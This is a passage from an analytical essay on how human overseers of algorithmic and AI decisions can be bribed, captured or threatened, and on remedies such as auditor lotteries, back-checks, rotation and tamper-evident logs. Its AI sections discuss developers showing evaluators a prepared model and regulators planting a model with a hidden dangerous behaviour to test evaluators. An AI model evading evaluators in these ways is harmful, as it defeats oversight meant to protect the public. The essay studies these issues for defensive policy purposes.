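Judges are more independent than bank employees, but they also have reputations to protect. When police in Kentucky jail someone, a court officer calculates a risk score and phones a judge, who decides within minutes whether the defendant must post money to be released. In early 2011, the officer told the judge only whether the risk was low, moderate or high. That June, a new law added a recommendation not to require money from low- and moderate-risk defendants. A judge could override it by giving a brief reason over the phone, such as "flight risk".

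Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used about 131,000 cases to measure how an algorithmic recommendation changed judges' decisions. The recommendation gave judges no new information about the defendant, because they already knew the risk level and the way it was calculated had not changed. It still raised the share of lenient decisions by 10 to 15 percentage points compared with high-risk cases, which had no recommendation. Among defendants just below the high-risk cutoff, lenient decisions rose by about 50 percent.

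Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, the mistake is visible, but nobody can tell whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have behaved well if released. After the new law, a judge could say that she had followed the legislature's advice. This explanation fits the results, although the data do not show what judges were thinking.

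Judges still often overrode the recommendation. The share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants they released without money bail rose from about 32 percent before the law to only about half afterwards. Some overrides may have been justified, but an unnecessary one mainly benefited the judge, who avoided the risk of a visible mistake while the defendant paid bail or stayed in jail.

Judges' overrides meant that Black defendants benefited less from the recommendation than white defendants with the same score. The Intercept (2020) reported an earlier finding that judges overrode moderate scores more often for Black defendants. The researcher Megan Stevenson interpreted this as judges reading the same label differently depending on the defendant's race. Albright's analysis puts more weight on differences between judges. Those who handled more Black defendants were less likely to follow the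 recommendation for defendants of any race, perhaps because it gave them less political protection in those places. Under either explanation, letting judges override the recommendation widened a racial gap that applying it uniformly might have narrowed.

A uniform rule would also have repeated the score's mistakes. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the scoring sheet, which added two points if the defendant had no verified local address or had lived in the area for less than a year. The manager of a charity that pays bail told The Intercept that her homeless clients return to court with the charity's help. A judge who knew this would have a good reason to disregard those two points.

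This suggests how a recommendation could affect the price of a bribe, though it is not evidence that judges took any. A judge who sold the release of a moderate-risk defendant would not have to override the recommendation, and could blame the legislature if the release went wrong. Selling a decision that went against the recommendation would be riskier and would probably cost more.

### Tax inspectors in Senegal

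Officials in Senegal seem to have resisted an algorithm by not carrying out some of the tax audits it selected. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, by Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, describes a large field experiment in which tax inspectors selected half of the country's annual audits and an algorithm that scored each firm's risk selected the other half. The audits selected by the algorithm were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than those selected by inspectors, and they detected 47 percent less tax evasion.

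The size of the difference is uncertain, because another version of the paper's abstract gives 18 points and 89 percent, but the inspectors did better in both versions. This is probably the strongest field evidence here that officials can have information an algorithm lacks, at least in a country where the data on firms are poor.

But the inspectors' results depend on how thoroughly they audit as well as on which firms they choose. An inspector can look harder at a firm he picked himself, so an algorithm might choose good targets and still appear to fail. Skipping an audit also in effect exempts the firm, without anyone having to write down a reason. An inspector might skip one because he knows the firm is honest, because he dislikes taking orders from a computer, or because the firm has paid him.

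The version with the 89 percent figure also reports that selecting firms by algorithm did not reduce corruption. Inspectors still decided what to report, so this makes sense if they collect bribes during the audit rather than when choosing whom to audit.

In *Discretion vs. Algorithms*, a separate study of Senegal's property tax, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2023) tried to distinguish corruption from ignorance. They randomly assigned neighborhoods to valuation methods that gave officials more or less discretion, then compared the registered values with licensed assessors' estimates of market value. In the latest version, Knebelmann and colleagues (2026) attribute the gaps in performance to officials' limited knowledge of property values rather than to collusion.

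### Child-welfare workers who caught wrong scores

The best example of overseers doing what lawmakers hope for comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports that a child may be in danger, a hotline worker decides whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending a social worker to the family. To help with that decision, software produces a score that predicts how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years. For a time, the software miscalculated some of the score's inputs, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low.

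*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later compared the scores workers saw with the correct ones. Workers were more likely to screen in a family when the score they saw was too low, although nobody had told them about the fault. Social workers often agreed after visiting. Among screened-in families whose displayed score was 11 to 15 but should have been higher, more than half went on to receive services.

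The workers' decisions also seemed to improve overall. Before the county introduced the score, social workers opened a new case for 18 percent of the families they investigated and linked another 19 percent to an existing case. Afterwards the figures were 21 and 23 percent. A comparison over time cannot rule out other causes. Nobody investigated the families whom workers screened out, so the data do not show how many of those decisions were mistakes.

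*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* attributes the workers' success to their access to the correct records in the county's data systems. Participants in the Dutch experiment also had a separate source of information, but the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did not. Green mentions Allegheny as an exception to his argument, but these differences suggest that overseers do better when they can check a result against something other than the system's own output.

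Private knowledge is also the best excuse for a corrupt override. A supervisor in Udaipur may really know that a nurse spent the day doing survey work, and an engineer may really know that Anton's equipment is broken, but if nobody else knows, nobody can check their claims. The Allegheny workers' information was useful but much less exclusive, because a colleague could open the same records and see whether an override made sense.

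### Telling corruption from honest failure

An overseer may accept a wrong result or change a right one for several reasons, which need different remedies. Deference means accepting the machine's output without checking it. Error means checking it and reaching the wrong conclusion. Bias means treating people with the same result differently because of a trait such as ethnicity or gender, often unintentionally. Corruption means deciding for private gain. A decision made out of fear may not be corrupt in the usual sense, but it is equally unreliable.

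| Cause | Likely pattern in the records | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | Few overrides, whoever gains from the mistakes | More time and a separate source of information |
| Error | Bad overrides that do not consistently favor anyone | Training, feedback, or a smaller role for the overseer |
| Bias | Decisions that differ by group when the machine's result is the same | Monitoring by group and clearer criteria |
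| Corruption or threats | Decisions that favor particular people or firms, especially when the stakes are high | Outside checks, penalties and protection |

Articles 14 and 26 deal mostly with deference and error. Training may help an honest overseer, but it could also teach a corrupt one which overrides look reasonable. Clearer explanations of the AI's output have the same drawback, because a corrupt engineer who can see that Anton's bid scored poorly on equipment knows which objection to raise.

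The patterns can also overlap, so one may be mistaken for another. A university that favors its own staff may appear biased toward a group when its assessors are in fact repaying favors. Bribery is even easier to pass off as deference, because an overseer who takes money to ignore a mistake can say she trusted the computer. Research on automation bias makes that excuse more believable.

One way to test an overseer's excuse that she lacked the skill to catch mistakes is to check whether they go uncorrected more often when somebody profits from them. Suppose a later check of her cases finds 80 wrong results that were about equally easy to spot. Little was at stake in 40 of them, and in the other 40 somebody gained a valuable contract. If she had corrected 24 of the low-stakes mistakes but only 10 of the high-stakes ones, lack of skill would be a poor explanation. Chance would produce a gap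 that large less than 1 percent of the time. The comparison would not show whether she took money or was afraid of the winning firms, but it would give investigators a reason to ask.

None of the studies described here documents a person who was bribed or threatened into approving or changing an AI system's decision, and most could not have found one. No outsiders tried to influence the participants in the experiments, and bail records and child-welfare files would not show a payment. The Senegalese audit study considered corruption, but its results concern inspectors in general, not a particular person paid to overrule the algorithm. In Albania, the alleged kickbacks and threats concern AKSHI's own tenders, not Diella's decisions. These studies therefore do not show how often people bribe or threaten the overseers of AI systems.

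## Who appoints, pays and checks the overseer

There is little direct evidence about who tries to influence the overseers of AI, so the best guide to keeping them honest comes from older kinds of oversight. Researchers have measured what happens when governments change how they appoint, pay and check pollution auditors, municipal accountants and hospital purchasing managers. Applying these results to AI is an inference, and it is weaker for some results than for others, because there are far fewer AI developers than factories or towns, and far fewer people who can judge the developers' work.

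### Auditors chosen and paid by polluting factories

Since 1996, many factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's water and air, and reported to the state pollution control board. The rules looked fairly strict, since auditors had to be recertified every two years, could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

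Plants shopped for lenient auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors had probably not taken all the readings they reported. The regulator, the auditors and the plants agreed that the reports were unreliable.

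With the board's help, the researchers changed the system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, for two years. They assigned each plant an auditor by lot and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. They also introduced back-checks, in which engineering colleges that never audited this class of plant made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers tied the fee to accuracy, paying 52,500 rupees per audit to the more accurate half of the auditors, 40,000 to the next quarter and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter.

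Toward the end, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, whose auditors did not expect it. At these plants, 29 percent of the audit readings falsely showed compliance with the legal limit. Many of these were just below the limit, perhaps because a very clean result would have looked suspicious. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80 percent.

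Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new one. For one common measure of organic waste in water, their readings there were about 27 milligrams per liter higher, a difference nearly as large as the legal limit of 30. The new system therefore changed how the same firms behaved, rather than just attracting more honest ones.

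About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This fits the board's habit of saving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The size of the effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

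### Why no single part of the package gets the credit

The researchers introduced the changes together because they had too few plants to test each one separately. The results therefore do not show what either the lottery or the back-checks would achieve without the other.

The parts probably depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with occasional back-checks. Without back-checks, a plant could bribe its auditor no matter who had made the appointment. If auditors had been assigned by lottery but paid the old fee, they would not have had enough money to do the work.

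The higher fee alone cannot explain the improvement. The researchers estimated that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant than making up the readings, while the new fee was only 21,000 rupees above the old price. An auditor could also have taken the higher fee and invented the readings. Even in the second year, the gap between the highest and lowest fees was 17,500 rupees, less than the extra cost of honest work. Auditors who did the work must have cared about something else too, such as keeping their certification or their place in the scheme.

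An auditor who invented readings for five plants, over three visits each, would have had a 96 percent chance of facing at least one back-check. There is tentative evidence that back-checks improved accuracy, because firms became more accurate at plants under the old rules after a recent back-check at one of them. The evidence that the accuracy payments worked is somewhat better. Reported pollution fell throughout the first year and then jumped when the payments began, while it stayed flat at the other plants. But the researchers did not randomize the timing of the payments, so something else could have caused the jump.

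### Italian auditors drawn by lot

A reform in Italy comes closer to isolating the effect of who appoints the overseer. Professional auditors, who serve three-year terms, must approve each municipality's accounts and advise on its budget. Mayors used to choose them, but in August 2011, during the European debt crisis, the national government replaced this system with a lottery. Each municipality switched when its current auditor's term ended, between 2012 and 2015. This allowed Vannutelli to compare municipalities that switched early with those still waiting, in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (2022).

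The lottery broke most of the visible ties between auditors and the places they audited.

| Share of auditors who | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| lived in the municipality | 31% | under 1% |
| served a second term there | 57% | 1% |
| shared a surname with a local politician | 7% | 1% |

Municipalities with a randomly drawn auditor increased their budget surpluses by 8 percent and their debt repayments by 9 percent without cutting spending. Their revenue from the local property tax rose by more than 20 percent, mainly because they taxed more property rather than raising rates. The improvement was larger in places that had more corruption investigations or a local resident as auditor before the reform.

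Choosing auditors by lottery can work by bringing in new people, by separating auditors from mayors they know, or by ending the hope of reappointment. Vannutelli found some evidence for each. Among small municipalities, most of the improvement came from those that drew someone new to municipal auditing. Municipalities with more than 5,000 people could draw only experienced auditors, but they improved too. The effects were concentrated where the new auditor lived at least an hour away. They were also stronger where the last auditor under the old system had been in his first term, and so had a reason to please the mayor.

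The study measured financial health, not bribery, and a mayor's friend can be a lax auditor without taking money. Residents who had to start paying property tax may also have disagreed with the national government about what counted as an improvement. In December 2019, large municipalities regained the power to appoint the heads of their audit committees, which partly reversed the reform.

### Who chooses the evaluators of AI developers

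American AI policy currently looks closer to Gujarat's old system than to the experiment. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given developers of the most advanced models until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. If each developer can pick its auditor and negotiate the fee, auditors with a reputation for harsh reports may struggle to find clients. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that one House bill would require outside audits, but that none of the 11 bills had reached a full House vote.

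A draft bill proposed by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, would have independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department and periodically evaluate developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), which summarizes a Politico article. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Anthropic has since said it will revise the draft, after safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

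The payment rule would stop a developer from offering a bonus for a favorable report, but not from switching evaluators after an unfavorable one. Suppose an evaluator makes a profit of $200,000 on each evaluation and expects five more from the same client. A critical report that raises the chance of losing that client by 50 percentage points costs the evaluator $500,000 in expected profit, even though the fee for the current evaluation is fixed. Registration is also a limited safeguard, since Gujarat's auditors needed certificates too.

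The evidence from Gujarat and Italy suggests that someone other than the developer should assign the evaluator. A government agency could do this by lottery, although the customs lottery in Madagascar shows that whoever runs it needs oversight too. Nearly 14,000 new auditors joined the Italian list, and it is less clear how well a lottery would work with the few candidates available to evaluate AI. If only four organizations could competently evaluate an advanced AI model, a developer would draw the same one again a quarter of the time, and could offer all four consulting work between draws. A lottery would therefore probably need to be combined with a ban on evaluators doing other business with developers.

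Developers also influence evaluators by controlling access to their models. They may decide which version an evaluator sees, for how long and with what tools. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has avoided taking payment from developers for its evaluations but has relied on them for access to models before release. An evaluator in this position could lose access after a harsh report, and with it much of its ability to do useful work.

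Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls properly on the day and switch them off afterwards. Similarly, an AI developer could let evaluators test a carefully prepared model while its own staff used a different one. A legal right of access would help only if it covered the models the company actually used and let evaluators choose when to inspect them.

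### Why higher pay fails without detection

In 1996 and 1997, the city of Buenos Aires tried to reduce corruption in its public hospitals by collecting data on the prices they paid for basic supplies. *Pay for honesty?* (2008), a brief from the anti-corruption research center U4, reports that the hospitals' purchasing managers earned $1,295 a month on average, about $375 more than they could have earned elsewhere. Managers with a larger premium had more to lose, but at first researchers found no relationship between the premium and the prices hospitals paid.

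The likely reason is that the managers were in little danger of losing their jobs. The city's data showed large deviations from market prices, yet nobody fired, disciplined or investigated a purchasing manager during that period. In Becker and Stigler's equation, a premium of $375 a month deters a monthly bribe of up to $375 if the chance of detection is 50 percent. If the chance is 5 percent, the same premium deters a bribe of only about $20, and doubling the premium raises this to $39.

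Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003) found in *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption* that prices fell by 15 percent in the first nine months of the crackdown, when managers could expect the most scrutiny. Prices later rose but stayed 10 percent below their original level. Pay made no difference in the first phase. In the later phase, when scrutiny was moderate, a 10 percent higher wage was associated with prices at least 2 percent lower.

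This pattern fits the theory, which predicts that pay matters most when the chance of detection is moderate. Even a poorly paid manager has enough to lose if detection is almost certain, while a well-paid manager has little to fear if it is almost impossible.

Venezuelan hospitals that paid their purchasing managers more also paid more for supplies, according to U4. Hospital staff put the chance of detecting graft at only 31 percent, and 40 percent of hospitals had never investigated possible graft. The researchers suspected that some hospital directors were colluding with their purchasing managers to take money from the hospital through both high salaries and corrupt contracts. This was speculation, but it suggests that the person who sets an overseer's pay may be involved in the corruption.

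### Paying the people who oversee AI

A skilled AI researcher in government may well earn less than she could elsewhere. If she earns $200,000 and an AI company would pay her $600,000, losing her job and moving to the company would triple her income. Governments are unlikely to match that offer, and could not keep up for long if companies kept raising pay.

A government can instead increase what an official loses if dismissed for misconduct, for example by barring her from working for any developer afterwards. Criminal penalties for bribery also matter more when the salary does so little to protect against it. But no plausible penalty for one official would match what some decisions are worth. If an unfavorable evaluation delayed a model and cost its developer $100 million, the deterrent would have to come mainly from what the developer stood to lose by corrupting the official. In the condition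 for a corrupt deal, this means raising G, although fining the payer may discourage confessions.

Institutions need independent income as well. In 2023 the British government used public money to set up what is now the AI Security Institute, inside its science and technology department. Public funding protects the institute from developers that might stop paying after a bad report, but it leaves the institute dependent on ministers, who may want those developers to invest in Britain and can cut its budget or replace its leaders.

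An industry can pay for its regulator without controlling it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget through fees on the organizations it licenses, but a power company that dislikes an inspection cannot withhold its fee. A levy on AI developers could work the same way, with the government choosing the evaluators and paying them from a common fund, much as the researchers did in Gujarat. The regulator's funding would be less secure if three developers provided most of the money, because shutting one of them down could cost it a third of its income.

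A regulator can also be captured through its leaders. The three main bills now before Congress would all put a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department, according to Hashim and colleagues. That department also promotes American business, so its leaders may be under pressure to favor the companies the regulator oversees. One of the bills, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would make influence over the regulator's leaders very valuable. A fixed term and protection from dismissal without cause would help a regulator's head resist a minister, but would also make a captured head harder to remove.

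### Audits of village roads and city governments

Honest appointments and good salaries don't ensure that anyone checks the overseer's work. Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), a study of road projects in 608 Indonesian villages, found that making an audit certain reduced missing spending by 8 percentage points, though almost a fifth of the money still went missing.

He measured this independently of the auditors' findings. His engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel they contained. The team then surveyed local prices and wages, and compared the estimated cost with what the village said it had spent. He also built short test roads to measure how much material is normally lost during honest construction. Without these independent measurements, a drop in reported problems could have meant that the auditors had become corrupt.

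Officials who expected an audit also gave more project jobs to their relatives. Olken suggests that they may have replaced one kind of corruption with another. AI evaluators might likewise stop accepting gifts from a developer but still hope that it will hire them later.

He also tested oversight by villagers, distributing hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. In some villages he added anonymous comment forms. On average, these measures had little effect on how much money went missing. The forms reduced the losses when schools handed them out, but not when neighborhood officials could direct them to their supporters. An anonymous complaint system can therefore fail if the officials under scrutiny choose who receives the forms.

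Since 2003, Brazil has chosen municipalities to audit at random, in public draws held alongside the national lottery. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) describes how the federal audit agency protects its staff from capture. The agency hires auditors by competitive exam, pays them well, and sends 10 to 15 of them to a municipality for one or two weeks. They examine projects listed in randomly selected inspection orders. If they notice clear corruption outside those projects, they have to tell headquarters, which decides whether to widen the audit, so a mayor gains less by befriending an auditor.

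The researchers found 8 percent less corruption in municipalities that had been audited before than in those facing their first audit. Later legal action was also 20 percent more likely in the previously audited municipalities. Both groups had the same chance of selection in each lottery, so the 8 percent measures only the effect of having been audited. It leaves out any reduction in corruption that the possibility of an audit may have caused everywhere.

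The researchers estimate that fear of legal consequences explains 72 percent of the reduction. The auditors sent their reports to prosecutors, the police and the courts, and about three-quarters of the irregularities they found involved corruption rather than poor administration. In the Indonesian villages, where most findings were procedural, prosecutions were rare. This difference may help explain why so much money still went missing there despite the audits, although the two studies measured corruption in different ways.

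### Back-checking an AI evaluation

A government could check AI evaluators by having a second team repeat a random sample of their tests. This would be easier in one respect than in Gujarat, because a factory's pollution changes from day to day, while a developer can preserve an exact copy of a model for someone else to test months later.

Checking AI evaluators would be harder in other respects. Gujarat's auditors and engineering colleges measured the same chemicals with the same equipment, but an evaluator's finding that a model could not help design a weapon depends on how hard and how skillfully he tried to make it help. A second team that gets the model to help may have caught a dishonest evaluator, or may just have had a better idea. One disagreement would prove little, so the government would need to see whether an evaluator's mistakes repeatedly favored developers.

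Such a pattern is hard to find in so few evaluations. At Gujarat's back-check rate of 20 percent, an evaluator who falsified three evaluations in a year would have only a 49 percent chance of being back-checked on any of them. To raise that chance to the 96 percent in the earlier example, the government would have to repeat two-thirds of all evaluations. It might be able to afford that for a dozen models a year, but it would need a second group of specialists who did not hope to work for the first group or for the developers.

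A regulator could also give evaluators a case whose answer it already knows. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could similarly train a model to have a hidden dangerous behavior and include it among the models an evaluator tests. This would be a good check on skill and effort, but a corrupt evaluator could still pass if he recognized the regulator's model. It would also miss an evaluator who tested honestly for everyone except the one company that paid him.

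### Rotation and lost expertise

In 1998, the German federal government ordered regular rotation in sensitive posts to break up the long relationships that help corrupt bargains last. Abbink's *Staff Rotation* (1999) tested the idea in a laboratory in Bonn, mostly with students.

Half the participants played firms and half played officials, although the instructions avoided those words. In each of 30 rounds, a firm could send an official money. The official could then make a choice that gave the firm 20 more points but took 6 from the official and 3 from each of the 16 people in other pairs. An official who accepted a bribe did not have to deliver the favor. Each accepted bribe carried a 0.3 percent risk that both players would lose all their earnings.

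When each firm played with the same official throughout, firms offered an average of 2.93 points per round. When the computer formed new pairs each round, the average fell 44 percent to 1.65, and harmful decisions due to bribery fell by two-thirds. A firm that met a different official each time had less reason to expect anything in return.

Later experiments broadly agree, but differ on whose behavior rotation changes. In Špalek's *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle* (2020), firms offered bribes as often under rotation as without it, but officials accepted fewer of them. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries were less likely to return a favor to a stranger. All of these experiments overstate how well rotation would work in practice, because real firms can find out who their new official is and ask her colleagues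 whether she keeps her promises.

Rotation also leads to a loss of knowledge, so an outsider may be less biased than an old acquaintance but less well informed. Abbink notes that officials have to settle into each new job and need broader training. The results of the Italian reform suggest that this loss matters, since a later summary by Vannutelli reports larger improvements where the auditors had more expertise.

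The trade-off is probably sharper in AI. An evaluator who needs six months to understand a developer's systems would spend half of a one-year posting learning them, but only a sixth of a three-year posting. The longer posting, however, gives the developer more time to win her over. Staggering the postings might be a reasonable compromise, since each team would then always have one member who is new and another who knows the systems well.

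### Movement between government and AI companies

An official who is rotated between developers can still leave to join one of them. Governments have also relied on people who have worked at AI companies, because few others have the necessary experience. Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, had earlier led research at OpenAI. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in 2025 and later joined Anthropic. Neither move is evidence of wrongdoing, and a ban on hiring from AI companies would deprive governments of some of their best candidates.

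Officials who used to work for a company may still feel loyal to it or own its shares. The shares are the easier problem, because a government can require officials to sell them and can keep those officials out of decisions about their former employer. An official's hope of a future job is harder to deal with.

A waiting period after she leaves government would weaken this incentive. It would also reduce what she could earn elsewhere, which would make her government job pay better by comparison. But a specialist who knows she will be unable to work in her field for two years may never join the government. Paying her during the waiting period would reduce this problem, and the cost would be small compared with the value of the decisions she makes.

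We can learn little from the studies of Gujarat and Italy about how long such a period should be. Italian auditors could find clients in thousands of towns and businesses, while an AI evaluator may have only a handful of possible employers, and she may have overseen all of them.

### Government evaluators inside AI companies

The strongest current proposal on access is the SAFE AI Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on November 19, 2026, and the discussion draft that followed would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Hashim and colleagues. Maloy said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) that the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes to check their work". It is not yet law, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

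This would remove the developer's power to choose and pay the evaluator. It could also make it harder to stage a test, because an evaluator who is there every week may notice that employees are using a different model from the one she was asked to examine.

American nuclear power plants have had resident inspectors since the 1970s. Federal rules require a plant to give them free office space and the same access as regular employees, and forbid staff to announce that an inspector has arrived. To keep inspectors from becoming too familiar with a plant, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has normally limited their time there to seven years. An AI law could copy most of these rules.

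Inspectors can miss a problem even when they work on site. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had resident inspectors during the years when leaking acid ate a large hole in its reactor lid. Workers discovered the hole in 2002, during repairs. An AI evaluator would have a harder job in one respect, because nuclear inspectors can compare a plant with a detailed license and decades of engineering standards, while the standards for a safe AI model are new and disputed.

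Bank supervision shows the risk of capture more clearly. Examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York worked inside the largest banks before the 2008 financial crisis. In 2009, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. He found that staff were often too deferential to the banks, and one employee reported seeing capture set in within three weeks on the job. Federal law already made senior examiners wait a year after leaving before they could work for a bank they had recently examined, but that rule could do little about examiners who came to see things as the bank did.

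Resident AI evaluators would face similar pressure. They would depend on the company's engineers to explain its systems, eat lunch with them, and perhaps earn a third as much. A government could reduce the risk by having the residents report to someone outside the company who did not know its staff, and by sending an unannounced visiting team to repeat some of their work. The visitors would have less of a relationship with the company to protect, and the residents could tell them where to look.

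## Limiting the override and protecting overseers from threats

Lotteries, independent pay and visiting inspectors all affect who holds the power to override. A government can also change the power itself, so that each decision is worth less to anyone trying to buy it. Courts and tender offices have long used most of these methods, but researchers have tested few of them separately.

### A power to stop an award

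An overseer who can replace the software's choice with his own can sell a contract outright. If he can only stop the award and send it back for another evaluation, he has less to sell. Let V again be what the contract is worth to one of Anton's rivals, and let h be the chance that the rival wins it after a stop. The condition for a corrupt deal becomes

p(W + F + G) < hV,

where p is the chance of detection, W is the value of the overseer's job, and F and G are the two parties' fines.

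Suppose the software ranks Anton first with a bid of 90,000, another firm second with 93,000, and the rival third with 100,000. The contract is worth 10,000 to the rival, who complains that Anton's paving machine is too old.

Under an open override, the head of the agency picks a reviewer who can set aside the ranking and choose the winner. The reviewer writes that he has "concerns about capacity" and gives the rival the contract. He would lose 60,000 if caught, and the chance of detection is 10 percent, so his expected loss is 6,000 and any bribe between 6,000 and 10,000 benefits both him and the rival. The agency pays 10,000 more than Anton's price, and nobody has to explain what was wrong with the second firm.

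With a limited override, a lottery picks the reviewer. He can stop the award only by naming a published criterion that Anton fails, and a new committee then evaluates the bids again. Anton has a few days to send papers for his machine. If he still fails, the second firm wins, so the rival wins only if that firm fails too. If the rival's chance of winning, h, is then 20 percent, the stop is worth 2,000 to him, much less than the 6,000 the reviewer needs. A deal would be possible only if h were above 60 percent.

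Limiting the override also restricts honest reviewers. If Anton's machine really is broken, a reviewer with an open override could award the contract to the second firm the same day. With a limited override, work on the road is delayed until the new committee decides, and the committee may repeat the original mistake.

A reviewer can still sell a delay to a rival bidder. Suppose the rival maintains the road under an old contract and earns 1,500 a month until the new one starts. A six-month stop is worth 9,000 to him even if he is certain to lose the tender. A one-month deadline for the second evaluation would reduce this to 1,500, as long as nobody could stop the award again on the same grounds.

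There is little direct evidence on how much corruption this limit prevents, but bills before the US Congress raise a similar issue for AI. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before release. If developers can release a model unless an official objects, they only need to bribe the official to stay silent, which leaves little trace. Requiring a signature creates a record of who approved the model, but it also lets an official extort money by refusing to sign.

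### Who reviews the case and what the reviewer sees

Each appeal needs a different reviewer because people are reluctant to admit their own mistakes. Choosing that reviewer by lottery also protects against the appointment of an ally. Suppose 2 of 20 reviewers would accept a bribe from the rival. An agency head who wants to help him can always appoint one of those two, while a lottery picks one of them 10 percent of the time. If the rules let the rival reject two drawn reviewers without giving a reason, his chance of getting one he can bribe rises to 28 percent.

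The evidence from Gujarat and Italy supports choosing overseers by lottery, although both lotteries assigned auditors rather than people who hear appeals. A lottery does not stop the rival from approaching the reviewer after the draw, so the time between the draw and the decision should be short.

A reviewer can't easily favor a relative if she doesn't know which file is his. Exam boards have long covered candidates' names for this reason. But the contents of a file may identify its owner, as with the bids on India's procurement portals. An applicant can also agree with a reviewer on an unusual phrase that will identify the file. Hiding names also prevents an honest reviewer from noticing that she is judging her cousin, so someone else has to check for conflicts of interest.

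Hiding names can also remove helpful judgment. When France's public employment service tested anonymous résumés in 2010 and 2011, participating employers became less likely to interview applicants from immigrant families or poor neighborhoods. These employers had agreed to take part, and they may have been making allowances for such applicants when they could identify them. The trial tested for discrimination, so it is weak evidence about bribery. An agency that hides names could restore them after each decision so that an auditor could check whether a reviewer's mistakes keep helping the same people.

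### The two-person rule for biometric identification

A second approver makes a corrupt decision harder to arrange if the two act independently. The AI Act requires two people to separately verify a match from remote biometric identification, such as using cameras to recognize faces in a crowd, according to the European Commission's published text.

The Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, gives the serious consequences of an incorrect match as the reason for the rule. Lawmakers seem to have been thinking about honest mistakes, and the rule works much less well against a reviewer who deliberately ignores a correct match. A fugitive who wants a correct match ignored has to corrupt only one reviewer, while someone who wants the authorities to act on a false match has to corrupt both. If 70 percent of reviewers would take a bribe, as in the earlier example, there is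 a 49 percent chance that both would and a 91 percent chance that at least one would.

Sending disagreements to a third reviewer would only partly help. The fugitive would then need two of the three, which would lower the 91 percent chance to 78. But two of three could also confirm a false match, so the chance of that would rise from 49 to 78 percent. It may be better to keep the rule and have an outsider look at a sample of the refusals.

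The rule also exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum uses if EU or national law considers a second check disproportionate. Reviewers in these areas are probably the most likely to face a threat or an order from a superior.

Extra approvers also cause delay, which proved costly in the Punjab experiment.

### Reasons, logs and appeals

If an overseer has to give reasons in writing, other people can check them, but a phrase like the Kentucky judges' "flight risk" is too vague to check. A useful reason names the criterion and the evidence. For example, a reviewer might write that the tender requires a paving machine built after 2015 and that Anton's registration gives 2011. If the reviewer misread the date, Anton can then show it. A careful liar can still write a specific and plausible reason, particularly about something that only he has seen.

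A log of overrides helps only if the overseer cannot edit it afterwards. The software can calculate a short code from each entry and the code of the entry before it. If somebody later changes entry 50, its code changes, and so does every code after it. The agency sends the latest code to an outside body each evening, so an auditor can see whether anyone has rewritten the earlier entries.

This method doesn't detect an entry that was false from the start. It also misses manipulation that the log doesn't cover, such as the rigged assignments at Toamasina.

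Publishing decisions gives people who lose unfairly some evidence, and an appeal lets them use it. In the EU, any person or organization can also report a suspected breach by an AI provider or deployer to the Commission's AI Office, using a tool described in CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*. A report might lead to an investigation of the company that made a hiring system, but Sari would still need a separate appeal to change her own result. Appeals also depend on people being free to make them, and the entrepreneur in Albania was allegedly kidnapped over his.

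### What Gujarat lost by sending inspectors at random

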